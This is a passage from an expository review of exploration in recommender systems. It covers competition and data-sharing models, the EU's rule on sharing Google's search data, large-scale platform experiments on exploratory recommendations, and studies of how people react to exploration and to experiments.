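- the single-user optimum, the largest possible R_A(1), which is the best a platform could do for someone if it had only that person's data;
- the global optimum, the largest possible R_A(N), which is the best it could do if everyone joined and it used the algorithm that suits them as a group.

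For example, let 100 users make two visits each. A familiar option is always worth 0.5. A new one is worth 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing, and a single trial reveals which. All the first visits happen at once, and the platform tries the new option on each user with probability f. On the second visits it uses whatever it has learned. With n users on the platform, each expects

$$R(n) = 1 - 0.1f + 0.2\left[1-(1-f)^n\right].$$

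A user who chooses the familiar option on both visits gets a total of 1. Trying the new option on the first visit lowers that user's first result by 0.1 on average, but if at least one user tries it, everyone's second result rises by 0.2 on average.

A lone user does best by trying the new option immediately, which gives a total of 1.1, the single-user optimum. With 100 users, the best plan is to try it on about 5% of them. Someone almost certainly tests it, but few users have to, so each user's expected total is 1.194, the global optimum.

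### Why separate data can protect a poor algorithm

Suppose all 100 users are on platform A and the platforms keep their data separate. A user who moves to B alone will be B's only source of data and can expect at most 1.1. A therefore keeps everyone as long as it provides at least 1.1, which it does for any f between about 0.7% and 100%. At 0.7%, there is only about an even chance that anybody tries the new option, while at 100%, A experiments on every user. Even if B set f at the ideal 5%, a user who moved there alone would expect only 1.005.

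In general, nobody wants to leave platform 1 if

$$R_{A_1}(N) \ge R_{A_2}(1).$$

Jagadeesan and colleagues proved, under mild assumptions about the algorithms, that equilibrium quality can take any value from the single-user optimum to the global optimum, but none outside that range. Competition therefore keeps quality from falling below the single-user optimum but doesn't push it any higher.

Even the floor holds only if users gather on one platform. If each of the 100 users picked a platform at random and both platforms used an f of 0.7%, each platform would have about half the data, and users would expect only about 1.06. Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge that quality can fall well below the single-user optimum if users randomize like this.

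They also argue informally that the order of entry can produce the worst outcome in the range. If one platform opens slightly earlier, it gets all the users and then only has to provide 1.1, because no user can do better by leaving on their own. In the simulations, by contrast, a head start was good for users because the incumbent still had to win 2,000 new users, who would compare its recent results with a rival's.

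### Free-riding when platforms share data

If having more data lets a platform keep its users despite a poor algorithm, an obvious remedy is to make the platforms share their data. A user who switches then loses nothing, because both platforms learn from all users.

But sharing creates a different problem. Suppose platform A explores at the ideal rate of 5% and gives its users 1.194. Platform B can skip exploration and use A's results, which gives a user who switches about 1.199. In the model, this tiny gain is enough to draw users away, so A can't keep the ideal algorithm.

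The platforms can settle only where a user no longer gains by avoiding a trial. A trial lowers the expected result of the first visit by 0.1 and raises that of the second by 0.2, but the second result rises only if none of the other 99 users tries the new option. The expected loss and gain are equal when there is a one-half chance that nobody else tries it, which requires an f of about 0.7%. Each user then expects 1.1, no more than they would alone, and about half the time the group never finds out whether the new option is better.

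Economists call this problem strategic experimentation. Patrick Bolton and Christopher Harris published the standard analysis in 1999. In their model, several people repeatedly divide their time between a safe option and a risky one, and everyone sees everyone's results. A cooperating group would spend all its time on the risky option until the evidence for it fell below some threshold. Self-interested people start to cut back earlier and leave the remaining trials to one another.

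Jagadeesan and colleagues showed that competing platforms with shared data reproduce this game, because each has to offer the algorithm a user would pick given what everyone else is doing. Without discounting, they find that quality falls strictly between the two benchmarks. Users then do better than in the worst outcome with separate data, but worse than in the best one. They conclude that a mechanism for steering the market towards its best outcome would be better than data sharing, but they don't say what it would be.

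### Why the two models agree

In Aridor and colleagues' model, strict competition leads to greedy algorithms and high regret. Jagadeesan and colleagues point out that this can count as a success, since a myopic user wants a greedy algorithm. If the users in their own model cared only about the first visit, the two benchmarks would coincide and competition would achieve them. Greedy competition therefore gives each user the best available result for that visit but serves users as a group poorly.

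The comparison also suggests that competition should discourage item exploration more than user exploration, at least if users look ahead. User exploration can improve the same person's later visits, so a rival that never did it would appeal less to anyone who planned to stay. Item exploration mainly helps other people, so a rival can win users by avoiding it. Where users are varied and options are stable enough for a greedy algorithm to learn without deliberate exploration, neither current nor future users lose much.

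### What the models leave out

Prices are the most important omission. In the example where firm B could never run its trial, it could have attracted its first user by paying them slightly more than the value of 0.1 successes. B's second user could then have expected 0.633 successes, against 0.6 at A, and all later users would also have chosen B. Aridor and colleagues suggest that prices might prevent death spirals in this way. Free services can't easily charge less, but they could show fewer advertisements to people who receive untested items.

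Neither model includes ordinary switching costs, such as the trouble of moving playlists or learning a new app. In Aridor and colleagues' model, users visit once and have no habits, while in Jagadeesan and colleagues' model, they can never switch after their first choice. People who find switching tiresome will tolerate some bad recommendations, so moderate switching costs probably protect exploration much as random users do, although large ones would protect a bad algorithm equally well.

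The firms also can't adapt to each other. Aridor and colleagues defend this as realistic, because firms rarely know how much a rival explores and even ordinary exploration algorithms are difficult to deploy. But a firm could notice that it is losing users and explore less for a while without knowing its rival's algorithm. Exploring less might stop a death spiral or only delay it, since the firm would also learn less. Finally, both models assume that all users have the same tastes and that the options never change. Firms that could specialize in different audiences might not need to compete for every user.

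Both papers rely on theory, and one also on simulations, rather than on data from real firms. A direct test would have to measure whether firms explore less after a rival enters, but outsiders can seldom observe how much a firm explores. Related research in economics has examined whether extra data bring diminishing returns, in which case a leader's advantage should stop growing. Aridor and colleagues reply that this research examined firms in isolation, whereas under competition a small lead in data determines which firm gets the next users, and their data widen the lead.

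### Rules that make search engines share user data

The European Union is about to try a form of data sharing under its Digital Markets Act, which requires Google to give other search engines anonymised data on what people search for, which results they see and what they click. Google's first version was of little use. *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the data were on average four and a half months old when they arrived, and that Google left out any query that fewer than 30 signed-in users had typed in identical form over 13 months.

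In July 2026 the European Commission imposed detailed terms for sharing Google's search data. Google must start sharing in January 2027, and AI chatbots that search the web also qualify to receive the data (European Commission, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, 2026). Google has appealed and objects that the anonymisation is insufficient (Schwartz, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*, 2026). The search engine DuckDuckGo asks who will check the figures Google reports on costs and filtering, since recipients of the data have to pass external audits (Rijo, *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*, 2026).

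The free-riding result is a reason to worry about requiring Google to share its search data with competitors. If Google places a little-known page high in its results and people click on it, competitors will learn that the page is good without testing it on their own users. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* sets a price based on the extra cost of sharing the data plus a reasonable return, with a further margin only in exceptional circumstances. That price doesn't normally compensate Google for the worse results its users received during the test. The Commission maintains that Google will keep all its incentives to innovate, because it doesn't have to share its algorithms and shares only part of its data. This addresses the concern that rivals will copy Google's technology, but not that they will benefit from its exploration.

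But several features of the rule should limit free-riding. In the model, both platforms see every result immediately. Google's rivals will wait at least seven days, which makes the data much less useful for news, and they won't receive unusually long queries or those with rare words. Each can have the data for at most five years and may not use them to reproduce Google's results systematically. Sharing also goes only one way, so Google can't free-ride. And a rival learns only about pages that Google chose to show, so it still has to explore to find good pages that Google has overlooked.

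In the model, a firm explores less because its users would otherwise leave for a rival with the same data. But the Commission puts Google's market share at over 90%, and few of its users are likely to notice an occasional untested result or switch because of it. Its smaller rivals are closer to the late entrants in the simulations, which had too little data to sustain exploration. For them, shared data could work like a longer warm-up, which raised Thompson sampling's share of the heavy-tail market from 31% to 75%. The rule could then lead them to explore more, although they might instead decide that they can learn enough from Google's results.

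Researchers may be able to use the rule to learn which effect is stronger. They could compare how often little-seen pages reach the top results before and after January 2027, in Europe and elsewhere, both on Google and on the search engines that receive its data. A fall on Google only in Europe would suggest free-riding. But if Google uses the same ranking system everywhere, any change might appear in all countries at once and be hard to attribute to the rule.

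## Live experiments on what exploration costs and returns

The theory so far describes how exploration shifts results between users, but a firm can't use it to predict how large the losses and gains will be on its own service. Since 2021, Google, Meta, Snap and Alibaba have published live experiments that measure parts of both, mostly on video feeds. Both are hard to measure because the standard way to test a change to a website is biased against exploration.

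### How ordinary A/B tests favour the greedy version

In an ordinary A/B test of a recommender, both versions recommend from the same catalogue and usually learn from the same data. If one version tries new videos and finds a good one, the other can recommend it too. Users of the version that explores see more bad recommendations, but both groups benefit from what it finds.

Suppose a platform has the first section's familiar option, which succeeds 60% of the time, and a new one that is equally likely to have any success rate. On the first day of a test, the exploring version shows the new option to 20 of its users, at an expected loss of 2 successes. Overnight, the results are added to both versions, and from then on both recommend whichever option looks better. This raises every later user's expected result by about 0.074, so if each group has another 1,000 users, each group gains about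 74 successes. The exploring version therefore finishes the test 2 successes behind on average, even though the platform gains about 147 successes overall.

*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) proves that this bias can reverse the result of a test. On its own, the greedy algorithm can get stuck, so its expected regret grows in proportion to the number of users. When it shares data with a UCB or epsilon-greedy algorithm, the other algorithm's trials correct the greedy algorithm's mistakes and keep its regret below a fixed limit. The exploring algorithm's regret keeps growing slowly because it keeps running trials, so the greedy algorithm looks better. But the test still ranks the two correctly if one is worse because it explores too much.

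This is the same free-riding that occurs between competing platforms with shared data, but inside one firm. Firms usually increase a new version's share of users in steps, and Li and colleagues suggest using those steps to check for free-riding. If the average result across all users falls as the apparent winner's share grows, its lead probably came from the other version's exploration.

In *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, Brennan, Lin and Peng (2023) found evidence of such leakage in a large test of a global recommender. A new version, used in some countries, recommended more recently published content. Users in the other countries, where the algorithm had not changed, also began to consume more recent content.

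### Dividing the catalogue as well as the users

Su and colleagues prevent this leakage with a "user-corpus-codiverted experiment", which divides the items as well as the users. For example, one random 5% of users can see only one random 5% of the catalogue, and another 5% of users can see only a different 5%. The recommender explores in only one group, and its discoveries there don't affect the other because the two groups share no items. All of a creator's videos go to the same group, because one video's success could otherwise help the creator's videos in the other group.

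The experiment's share of users has to match its share of items. If 5% of users explored the whole catalogue, each item would get about a twentieth of the trials it would get after a full launch, and the catalogue would hardly change.

Su and colleagues ran this experiment on a short-video service with billions of users. The exploring version reserved some places in the feed for new and little-seen videos, while the other filled every place with the usual recommender. To avoid counting the extra exposure itself as success, they stopped exploring a video once it had received a set number of positive responses, and counted only the responses it received after that. The number of videos that passed each threshold changed as follows:

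| Positive responses after exploration | Period | Change in number of videos |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 7 days | +119.4% |
| More than 1,000 | 7 days | +58.5% |
| More than 10,000 | 3 months | +48.2% |
| More than 1 million | 3 months | +51.0% |
| More than 10 million | 3 months | +53.8% |

The gains at the highest thresholds matter most because they show that exploration did more than give obscure videos a modest audience. The group without exploration had about a third fewer major hits, although its videos were a random sample of the same catalogue. The gap widened over time because creators in the exploring group went on to make more successful videos.

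These results show a benefit to creators and the catalogue, but not yet to viewers. Viewers have limited time, so with more hits they might only spread the same enjoyment over more videos. Su and colleagues aimed to keep the reserved places' effect on users' experience roughly neutral, but they published no figure for that effect.

Dividing the catalogue can also reduce viewing. *The Price of Isolation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports tests at Snap in which every group had the same recommender, so any difference had to come from the test design. With the share of viewers held at 10%, cutting the share of creators they could see from 70% to 10% reduced viewing time for exploratory content by 12.3% and the number of stories people watched to the end by 19.0%. In a smaller group, with 2% of viewers and 2% of creators, viewing time for exploratory content was 29.8% lower. The effects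 on the whole feed were roughly a tenth as large.

Both groups in Su and colleagues' experiment had equally small catalogues, so the comparison between them is still fair. But the percentage gains may not carry over to a full launch, where new videos would compete with the other 95% of the catalogue.

### From a larger catalogue to more satisfied users

Su and colleagues tested whether viewers benefit from a larger catalogue by hiding a random part of it from 5% of users for four weeks and comparing them with another 5% who could see everything. Each user lost a different set of videos, which stayed hidden throughout. The recommender still chose from the same number of candidates, so any effect had to come from the quality of those candidates.

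The experiment measured how many people per day used the service and had a satisfying experience, as predicted by a model of survey answers. This number fell by a growing amount over the four weeks, roughly in proportion to the drop in the number of videos with a real audience. Su and colleagues conclude that exploration, which increases the number of such videos, raises satisfaction in the long term.

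That conclusion combines two separate experiments. One showed that exploration produces more successful videos, and the other showed that hiding videos makes people less satisfied. Neither followed the same users from the drawbacks of exploration to its later benefits. Hiding videos at random also removes proven favourites that people would have watched, while exploration adds videos whose absence they hadn't noticed, so the two changes aren't exact opposites.

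A larger catalogue probably also brings diminishing returns, as Su and colleagues acknowledge. Shen and colleagues explain why with a model in which a viewer watches the best match available. If a few matches are far better than the rest, showing the viewer only a share p of the catalogue lowers the expected quality of the best match by approximately

$$L(p) = 1 - p^{1/\alpha},$$

where a smaller α means that the best matches stand out more. The size of the catalogue doesn't appear in the formula, so a very large platform loses the same percentage as a smaller one. An α of about 15 roughly reproduces the 12.3% fall at Snap. With that value, halving a catalogue lowers the quality of the best match by 4.5%, but enlarging it by half raises it by only 2.7%. Exploration would still help viewers, but by less than a straight line through Su and colleagues' results suggests.

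### When exploring users gain immediately

Su and colleagues also tested a gentler form of exploration, a ranker based on Thompson sampling. The usual ranker sorts videos by the estimated chance that a user will watch them to the end. The new one sorted them by a random draw from the plausible values of that chance, so videos with uncertain estimates sometimes rose to the top. It served 0.3% of traffic for six weeks, alongside a comparison group of the same size.

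Positive responses to fresh videos rose by 1.2% to 2.6%, depending on the videos' age. Users also responded positively to 1.25% more topics, and the number of satisfied daily users increased.

So few people were exploring that their trials could barely change the catalogue, and both groups could benefit from anything the platform learned. The increase in satisfied users therefore probably came from the recommendations themselves. Su and colleagues suggest that people discovered new interests and that viewers of short videos like fresh material. If so, the people who received the exploratory recommendations benefited straight away and sacrificed nothing. The ranker's uncertainty was also about the same for heavy and light users, so neither should have received much more exploration than the other.

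Mild exploration also changed the catalogue less. In a codiverted test of this ranker, the number of videos that passed 100 responses rose by only 5.3%, and the number that passed 1,000 rose by only 5.7%. When the platform reserved places for new videos, those numbers rose by 119% and 59%. A firm that avoids a visible loss to users may therefore miss most of the videos that stronger exploration would discover.

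In a further test, Su and colleagues collected data from some users and measured the benefit to others. One group received recommendations chosen by Thompson sampling, and another received the usual ones. They trained a model on each group's data and used both models, without any exploration, to serve other users. People served by the model trained on the exploration data were more satisfied, and their lead kept growing over three months. Su and colleagues show this gain only in a graph and don't report how the people who supplied the data fared.

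### Seeing exploratory videos and learning from them

Meta separated the two effects more directly on Facebook Watch, its video service. Mahajan, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *PIE*, describe a four-week test in which about 6% of what some users saw was exploratory videos, from creators the user hadn't engaged with before. Meta also trained two copies of its recommender on equal amounts of data, but included results from exploration in only one copy's data.

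Combining these choices gave four groups of users. Compared with people who had neither exploratory videos nor the recommender trained on exploration data, the other three groups changed as follows:

| What users had | Engagement | Strong connections to creators | Strong connections to new creators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory videos only | −0.53% | +0.55% | +0.11% |
| Better-informed recommender only | +0.28% | No significant change | No significant change |
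| Both | No significant change | +3.50% | +0.85% |

A strong connection means a user engaged with the same creator at least a certain number of times within a certain number of days. Meta keeps both numbers secret.

The 0.53% loss is one of the few published figures for how much exploration harms users in the short term. The paper's abstract mentions only the gains in connections.

People who had only the better-informed recommender gained 0.28% without seeing any exploratory videos, so they benefited from other people's exploration. If the two effects simply add up, people who had both lost about 0.25%, although the test found no significant change for them. A firm could therefore be tempted to show exploratory videos to only a minority of users. If a few users could supply enough data for the full 0.28% gain, total engagement would rise as long as fewer than about 53% of users explored,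 but those users would bear the losses while everyone else benefited.

The results for connections suggest a different tradeoff. Exploratory videos alone raised strong connections by 0.55%, and the better-informed recommender alone had no significant effect, but together they raised strong connections by 3.50%. This is probably because a recommender that has learned from exploration can follow up when a particular user likes a new creator. Much of the benefit therefore went to the same people who saw the exploratory videos, which is the aim of user exploration.

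The value of the new connections to users is less clear. The system repeatedly offers people videos from promising new creators, so some increase in connections is built into the method. Mahajan and colleagues chose this measure because connections are correlated with later engagement, but people who watch a lot will tend to have more of both. During the four-week test, people who had both exploratory videos and the better-informed recommender didn't watch significantly more or return significantly more often.

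### Exploring one person's tastes

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems*, tested whether users benefit from exploration of their own tastes. Their experiments at Google compared three changes to a recommender:

- Extra randomness: training encouraged the recommender to spread its choices more evenly over the catalogue.
- A reward for discovery: if a user enjoyed something on a topic they hadn't engaged with in the past week, training counted that success four times over.
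- A reward with a marker: the system also marked these discoveries in the user's history, to help later recommendations build on them.

Extra randomness didn't significantly improve users' overall enjoyment, and a larger amount made it slightly worse. The reward for discovery improved enjoyment significantly, and the benefit grew over the six-week test. Users in the discovery-reward group also engaged with more topics than those in the comparison group, and the gap widened.

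Chen and colleagues tested the marker for two weeks against the version that had only the reward. The marker improved enjoyment further and brought people back on more days. A larger number of casual users, who had been active on one to four days in the previous two weeks, became core users, the most active group.

Tests on past data help to explain why randomness did worse. The reward for discovery and the higher level of randomness produced about the same variety of topics, and both predicted people's choices less accurately than the original recommender, scoring 0.063 and 0.053 respectively against its 0.070. But the reward increased the share of recommendations that were both new to the user and welcome, while randomness reduced it. In live use, rewarding unfamiliar creators instead of unfamiliar topics made no difference to enjoyment, so novelty alone doesn't seem to be enough to increase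 it.

In these tests, the users who received unfamiliar recommendations also came back more often. This is what should happen if exploration is an investment on the user's own behalf, and it gives the firm a commercial reason to explore. But the original recommender already chose some items at random, so the tests compare amounts and kinds of exploration and don't measure what happens without any. Chen and colleagues show the live gains only in graphs. Two weeks is also too short to tell whether newly active users stayed active.

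### Exploration guided by language models

Ordinary recommenders learn from what people have already watched, so they have little basis for suggesting an interest that a user has never shown. Since 2024, Google has tried using language models to suggest such interests, because they can draw on general knowledge. *LLMs for User Interest Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a language model predicts a new topic from two in a user's history, and an ordinary recommender then picks videos on that topic. In live use on a short-video platform, this produced more novel recommendations than any existing system in the comparison. People responded to them about as well as to recommendations from systems that only exploit known interests, and both watch time and the number of active users rose.

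An improved version added a second language model, trained on users' reactions, to choose among the suggestions. In *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2025), Wang, Liu and colleagues found that this made people more satisfied and increased the number of interests they engaged with, but slightly reduced novelty. *Serendipitous Recommendation with Multimodal LLM* (2025) describes a live test, lasting more than 30 days, of a model that could also interpret video frames. That model too beat existing exploratory systems on novelty and quality.

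These results agree with Chen and colleagues' finding that well-chosen exploration can please users immediately. But the largest published effects on overall use are tiny. In *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a short description of each user's interests, along with some new ones to explore. After more than 30 days, watch time was 0.04% higher, or about a second and a half a day for someone who watches an hour a day, and the number of active users was 0.03% higher. Both gains are statistically significant because the platform has billions of users, and both were improvements to a recommender that Google had already optimized for years.

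This system suggested videos for existing interests as well as new ones, so exploration may not account for the whole gain. Videos for new interests reached users 41% less often than videos for existing ones, but users who saw them were 13.6% more likely to watch. Wang, Huang and their co-authors take this as a sign that the ranker undervalues unfamiliar material. But the ranker may have let through only the most promising exploratory videos, in which case showing more of them would lower the average watch rate.

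### Better choices of what to explore, and for whom

Two other recent experiments show how much the results of exploration depend on selection. *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a change to an existing exploration system on a Google short-video service. The change stopped the system from showing new videos to people unlikely to enjoy them. The system skips a user if their predicted chance of satisfaction is more than two standard deviations below the video's average so far.

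In a codiverted test, this reduced the number of exploratory showings by 20%, and people were more satisfied with the new videos they saw. Even so, the number of videos that the main recommender could use rose by 10%. Much of the earlier exploration had evidently burdened viewers without helping anyone later. Because the test compared two systems that both explored, it shows that the platform could explore with less burden on viewers, but it doesn't show that exploration was worth the remaining burden.

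Alibaba reports a less encouraging result for undirected exploration. Fan, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *From Waste to Discovery*, tested ways to broaden the short-video feed on Taobao, its shopping service. One version inserted random videos from categories that a user hadn't seen in the past 15 days. The number of categories people discovered rose by 0.12% and total video views fell by 0.17%, but neither change was statistically significant.

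Alibaba instead adopted a version that collects videos that the ranker scored highly for a user over the past month but that were never shown for lack of room. The number of categories discovered rose by 3.47% and the number of videos watched to the end by 2.62%, with no significant change in total views.

Fan and colleagues trace the failure of random choices to overconfident predictions. The ranker overestimated clicks by about 4% in familiar categories, 15% in unfamiliar ones, and 24% when the platform boosted unfamiliar videos. They conclude that a platform can explore without reducing engagement if it avoids videos whose clicks its model predicts poorly.

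That advice fits Google's results on user exploration, but it nearly defeats the purpose of item exploration, because the videos a model can't predict well are the ones a platform needs to learn about. Alibaba's method mostly makes better use of its recommender's existing predictions. Alibaba's ordinary A/B test was also unlikely to show the value of the random version, because the comparison group could benefit from anything the trials revealed.

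Different users gained in different experiments. On Taobao, new categories' share of what people saw rose by 8.91 percentage points among the most active users but didn't rise among the least active, who had few unseen high-scoring videos available. Wang, Liu and their co-authors also found that the number of interests grew more among active users, perhaps because those users' reactions supply more of the model's training data. In the test of written interest descriptions, however, casual users accounted for most of the increase in satisfying watch time. Casual users may therefore gain little from methods that depend on a long personal history, and more from a language model that can guess well from little data.

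### A discovery that kept people awake

Nearly all of these experiments treat more use of a service as a sign that its users are better off. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a case where this was plainly doubtful. A large short-video platform wanted people to use it less at night, so between 1 and 5 a.m. it showed a randomly chosen group of users more videos in which celebrities encouraged them to rest.

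During the week of the campaign, these users' late-night use rose by 14.75% and their total use by 2.18%. Use remained higher for several weeks after the campaign ended. Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had been showing some people less celebrity content than they wanted. In their account, the campaign made it show them more, people responded, and the recommender kept supplying similar videos afterwards. The platform's records of what people saw and watched fit this explanation, but the experiment didn't test it separately from the campaign.

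By the usual measures, this user exploration was very successful. It revealed an interest that the recommender had missed, and it increased use far more, and for longer, than the language models at Google did. The people who received the unfamiliar videos were the same people who watched more afterwards, but many of them slept less as a result.

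## How people respond to exploratory recommendations and to experiments

Researchers have used smaller experiments, mostly online and with paid participants, to study whether people notice exploration and whether they would mind if they knew about it. Watch time doesn't measure either of these.

### How much exploration people tolerate

In *Short-Term Satisfaction and Long-Term Coverage*, Schnabel, Bennett and colleagues (2018) asked over 600 people to choose a film from an invented streaming service. Participants could save films to a shortlist, and a panel showed them five recommendations. For one group, all five were based on the films each participant had saved. For the other five groups, between one and five of the recommendations were random films. The researchers used random films to find out the worst harm that exploration could do, according to Microsoft's *Improving AI Systems with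 Human Feedback and no Heartburn*.

One or two random films had no significant effect on how relevant, helpful or transparent people found the recommendations. With more random films, all three ratings fell significantly. People also clicked on the recommendations and saved them to their shortlists much less often.

The fall in clicks can also reduce how much the platform learns. In the basic bandit model, every trial produces a result, but people can ignore a film in a list. If most of the list is random, they may get annoyed and stop looking at it.

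The result for one or two films doesn't show that light exploration is harmless. With about 100 people in each group, a study will miss a difference of 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings vary between people) about 70% of the time. In Meta's far larger test, exploratory videos reduced engagement by 0.53%, an effect too small to detect in a study of this size. Participants also made only one choice, from a panel they were free to ignore, whereas a driver who has turned onto a slow road can't ignore it.

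Bao, Danwitz and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity and Consistency in Algorithm-Guided Exploration*, studied advice about choices with immediate consequences. In each round of their game, participants chose one of ten boxes to open, 70 times in all, and earned points each time. The boxes had different average payoffs, which participants could learn only by opening them. For three quarters of the 587 people in the analysis, an algorithm recommended a box before each choice. The algorithm gave uncertain boxes a bonus, much as UCB does, and the researchers varied the size of the bonus. They chose the largest and smallest bonuses so that the algorithm, playing alone, would earn about 61 points per choice with either one.

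People who received the most exploratory advice followed it 39% less often than those who received the least exploratory advice. The two groups earned nearly the same on average, 60.0 and 60.4 points, while people without advice earned 58.9.

Free-riding can't explain this reluctance, because each participant would have kept all the benefits of exploring. Bao and colleagues suggest that people treat consistent advice as a sign of expertise, and exploratory advice keeps changing. The 39% figure probably overstates the reluctance, because advice to exploit often matches what people would have done anyway. Also, if someone declined to open an uncertain box, it stayed just as uncertain, so the algorithm would usually recommend it again. But when Bao and colleagues used a statistical model to allow for people's own preferences, participants were still more willing to follow an algorithm that explored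 less than they themselves did.

Users may refuse exploratory advice from navigation apps and restaurant guides simply because it looks erratic, even when following it is in their own interest. The theory of incentive-compatible advice leaves this problem out.

Tolerance probably also differs between people. In *Modeling User Exploration Saturation*, Ayiku, Emebo and Osei (2026) ran four standard recommenders on old records of film ratings and music listening, and found that the benefit of more varied recommendations levelled off sooner for users with short histories. This is only weak evidence about tolerance, because the users never saw the recommendations. The main measure was whether a list contained the item the user later chose, which is hard to predict from a short history whether or not the user enjoys novelty.

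### Telling people which recommendations are exploratory

Platforms commonly mix exploratory items into their ordinary recommendations without marking them. *An Empirical Analysis on Transparent Algorithmic Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Kim, 2021) compares this practice with telling users which items are exploratory. In the study, 94 people each chose a film on two versions of an invented film site. In one version, 40% of the recommendations were random films, mixed in unmarked. The other version kept the recommendations personal and put the random films in a separate panel labelled "Random movies".

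Most measures were better when the site labelled its random films. People opened, saved or chose those films 1.71 times on average with labels and 0.97 times without. On a scale from 0 to 4, average satisfaction was 3.30 with the labelled panel and 3.01 without it, and average trust was 3.17 with it and 2.94 without. Several people complained that the unlabelled recommendations seemed random, so at least some users notice when two films in five are untested.

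The label itself may not have caused the improvement. The labelled version also gave people a list of recommendations with no random films, and they might have liked this list just as much without the label. Kim also excluded anyone who gave a low rating to the film they finally chose, so the results leave out people whom either version served badly.

Even so, the result is surprising, because incentive-compatible advice works only if users can't tell which recommendations are exploratory, and Kim's participants explored more when they knew. This is probably because someone reading about an unfamiliar film risks almost nothing, whereas a diner who tries an unfamiliar restaurant risks a bad meal. A platform whose users browse may therefore lose little by labelling its exploration. If a navigation app labelled a route as a test, few drivers would probably take it.

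### Whether people object to experiments as such

People might enjoy a panel of random films and still object to being part of an experiment. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) found that people often object to an experiment even when they accept both policies it compares.

In the first of their 16 studies, 413 people read about a hospital director who wants to prevent deadly infections. Some read that the director would print safety precautions on the back of doctors' badges, and others that the director would display them on posters. The rest read that the director would "run an experiment by randomly assigning patients" to one or the other. On a scale of appropriateness from 1 to 5, the badges averaged 3.93, the posters 4.35 and the experiment 2.74. The experiment scored 0.94 standard deviations below the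 badges and 1.32 below the posters, both large differences for a study of this kind.

The 16 studies had 5,873 participants. Outside medicine the effect was smaller, averaging 0.44 standard deviations in six areas, including retirement plans and self-driving cars. It was not significant in a seventh, basic income. Health-care workers objected to medical experiments about as strongly as the public did.

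Participants' explanations were inconsistent. In the four studies where Meyer and colleagues analysed them, 18% of those who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked or told the people affected. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a single policy made this complaint, although those descriptions didn't mention consent either. Of those who read about an experiment, 24% objected to "playing with lives", treating people as guinea pigs or something similar, compared with only one of the 791 people who read about a single policy.

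*Critical Condition* (Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn, 2019) reached the opposite conclusion about companies. In six studies, people judged changes in corporate policy and experiments that tested those changes. For one study, Mislavsky and colleagues planned to ask, "Is it okay for Amazon to do this?" People accepted an experiment when they accepted every policy it tested, even if it involved deception, unequal outcomes and no consent. When they objected to one of the policies, they also objected to the experiment, but if anything they found it more acceptable than that policy.

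*Experimentation Aversion* (Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn, 2019), a reply to Meyer and colleagues, showed how people can appear to dislike experiments when they don't. For example, an experiment might give people one of two desserts, one containing dairy and the other peanuts. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and a different 30% can't eat peanuts, 30% would object to each dessert but 60% would object to the experiment. The right comparison is therefore between the experiment and the policy each person likes least.

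Meyer and colleagues had asked each participant about only one decision, so their data didn't show which policy each person liked least. Dietvorst and colleagues estimated this for seven scenarios by pairing ratings from different people. Ratings averaged 3.48 for the experiments and 3.44 for the estimated least favourite policies, so the aversion disappeared. They criticized the wording of the two remaining scenarios, both medical. In the hospital story, for example, only the description of the experiment reveals that the director has two ways to save lives and is withholding one from each patient.

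Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, then asked 1,955 people to rate both policies and the experiment, which made it unnecessary to estimate anyone's least favourite. Each person considered one of five scenarios, and also ranked the three decisions:

| Scenario | Average rating of each person's least-liked policy | Average rating of experiment | Ranked experiment best | Ranked experiment worst |
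|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital safety checklist | 3.63 | 3.33 | 37% | 46% |
| Drugs at a walk-in clinic | 3.86 | 3.47 | 59% | 37% |
| Consumer genetic testing | 3.65 | 3.17 | 23% | 55% |
| Employee retirement plans | 3.77 | 3.36 | 34% | 49% |
| Self-driving cars | 3.31 | 3.62 | 42% | 31% |

In four of the five scenarios, people rated the experiment 0.24 to 0.39 standard deviations below their least-liked policy. Across all five, 24% objected to the experiment without objecting to either policy. The dessert argument can't explain their answers, although the wording might. Dietvorst and colleagues had already warned that asking the same people about all three decisions wouldn't correct misleading descriptions.

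In 2023, Mazar, Elbaek and Mitkidis replicated one of the original studies, but mostly failed to find an aversion to experiments in six studies with altered scenarios. They concluded that the aversion doesn't generalize. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, replied that the new studies had changed too many things at once to show which change mattered. For instance, participants had to rate several hospitals on six questions each, and may have stopped paying attention.

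These findings are easier to reconcile if people disagree with one another about experiments. In the walk-in clinic scenario, most people ranked the experiment best of the three options, but its average rating was the lowest because many of the others strongly disliked it. A sizeable minority seems to object to experiments as such, and how many people do so depends on the setting and the description. They may be too few to affect the average in studies of ordinary corporate decisions, but they can pull it down despite the majority's approval in stories about a doctor who experiments on patients.

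### The dispute over Facebook's emotion experiment

The best-known public outcry over a platform's experiment came in 2014, after the results of a Facebook study were published. For one week in January 2012, Facebook had hidden some emotionally positive posts from one group of users and some negative posts from another, without telling them, to see whether this changed the mood of their own posts. The experiment covered about 689,000 people and changed their use of emotional words very slightly.

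Meyer and colleagues include the Facebook case among controversies that they think reflect a general dislike of experiments. Dietvorst and colleagues argue that people objected in such cases because at least one of the policies was objectionable in itself. The case fits both explanations. Facebook's algorithm already chose which posts people saw, which rarely caused such anger. But hiding friends' good news to see whether it makes someone sadder would probably offend people even if Facebook did it to everyone.

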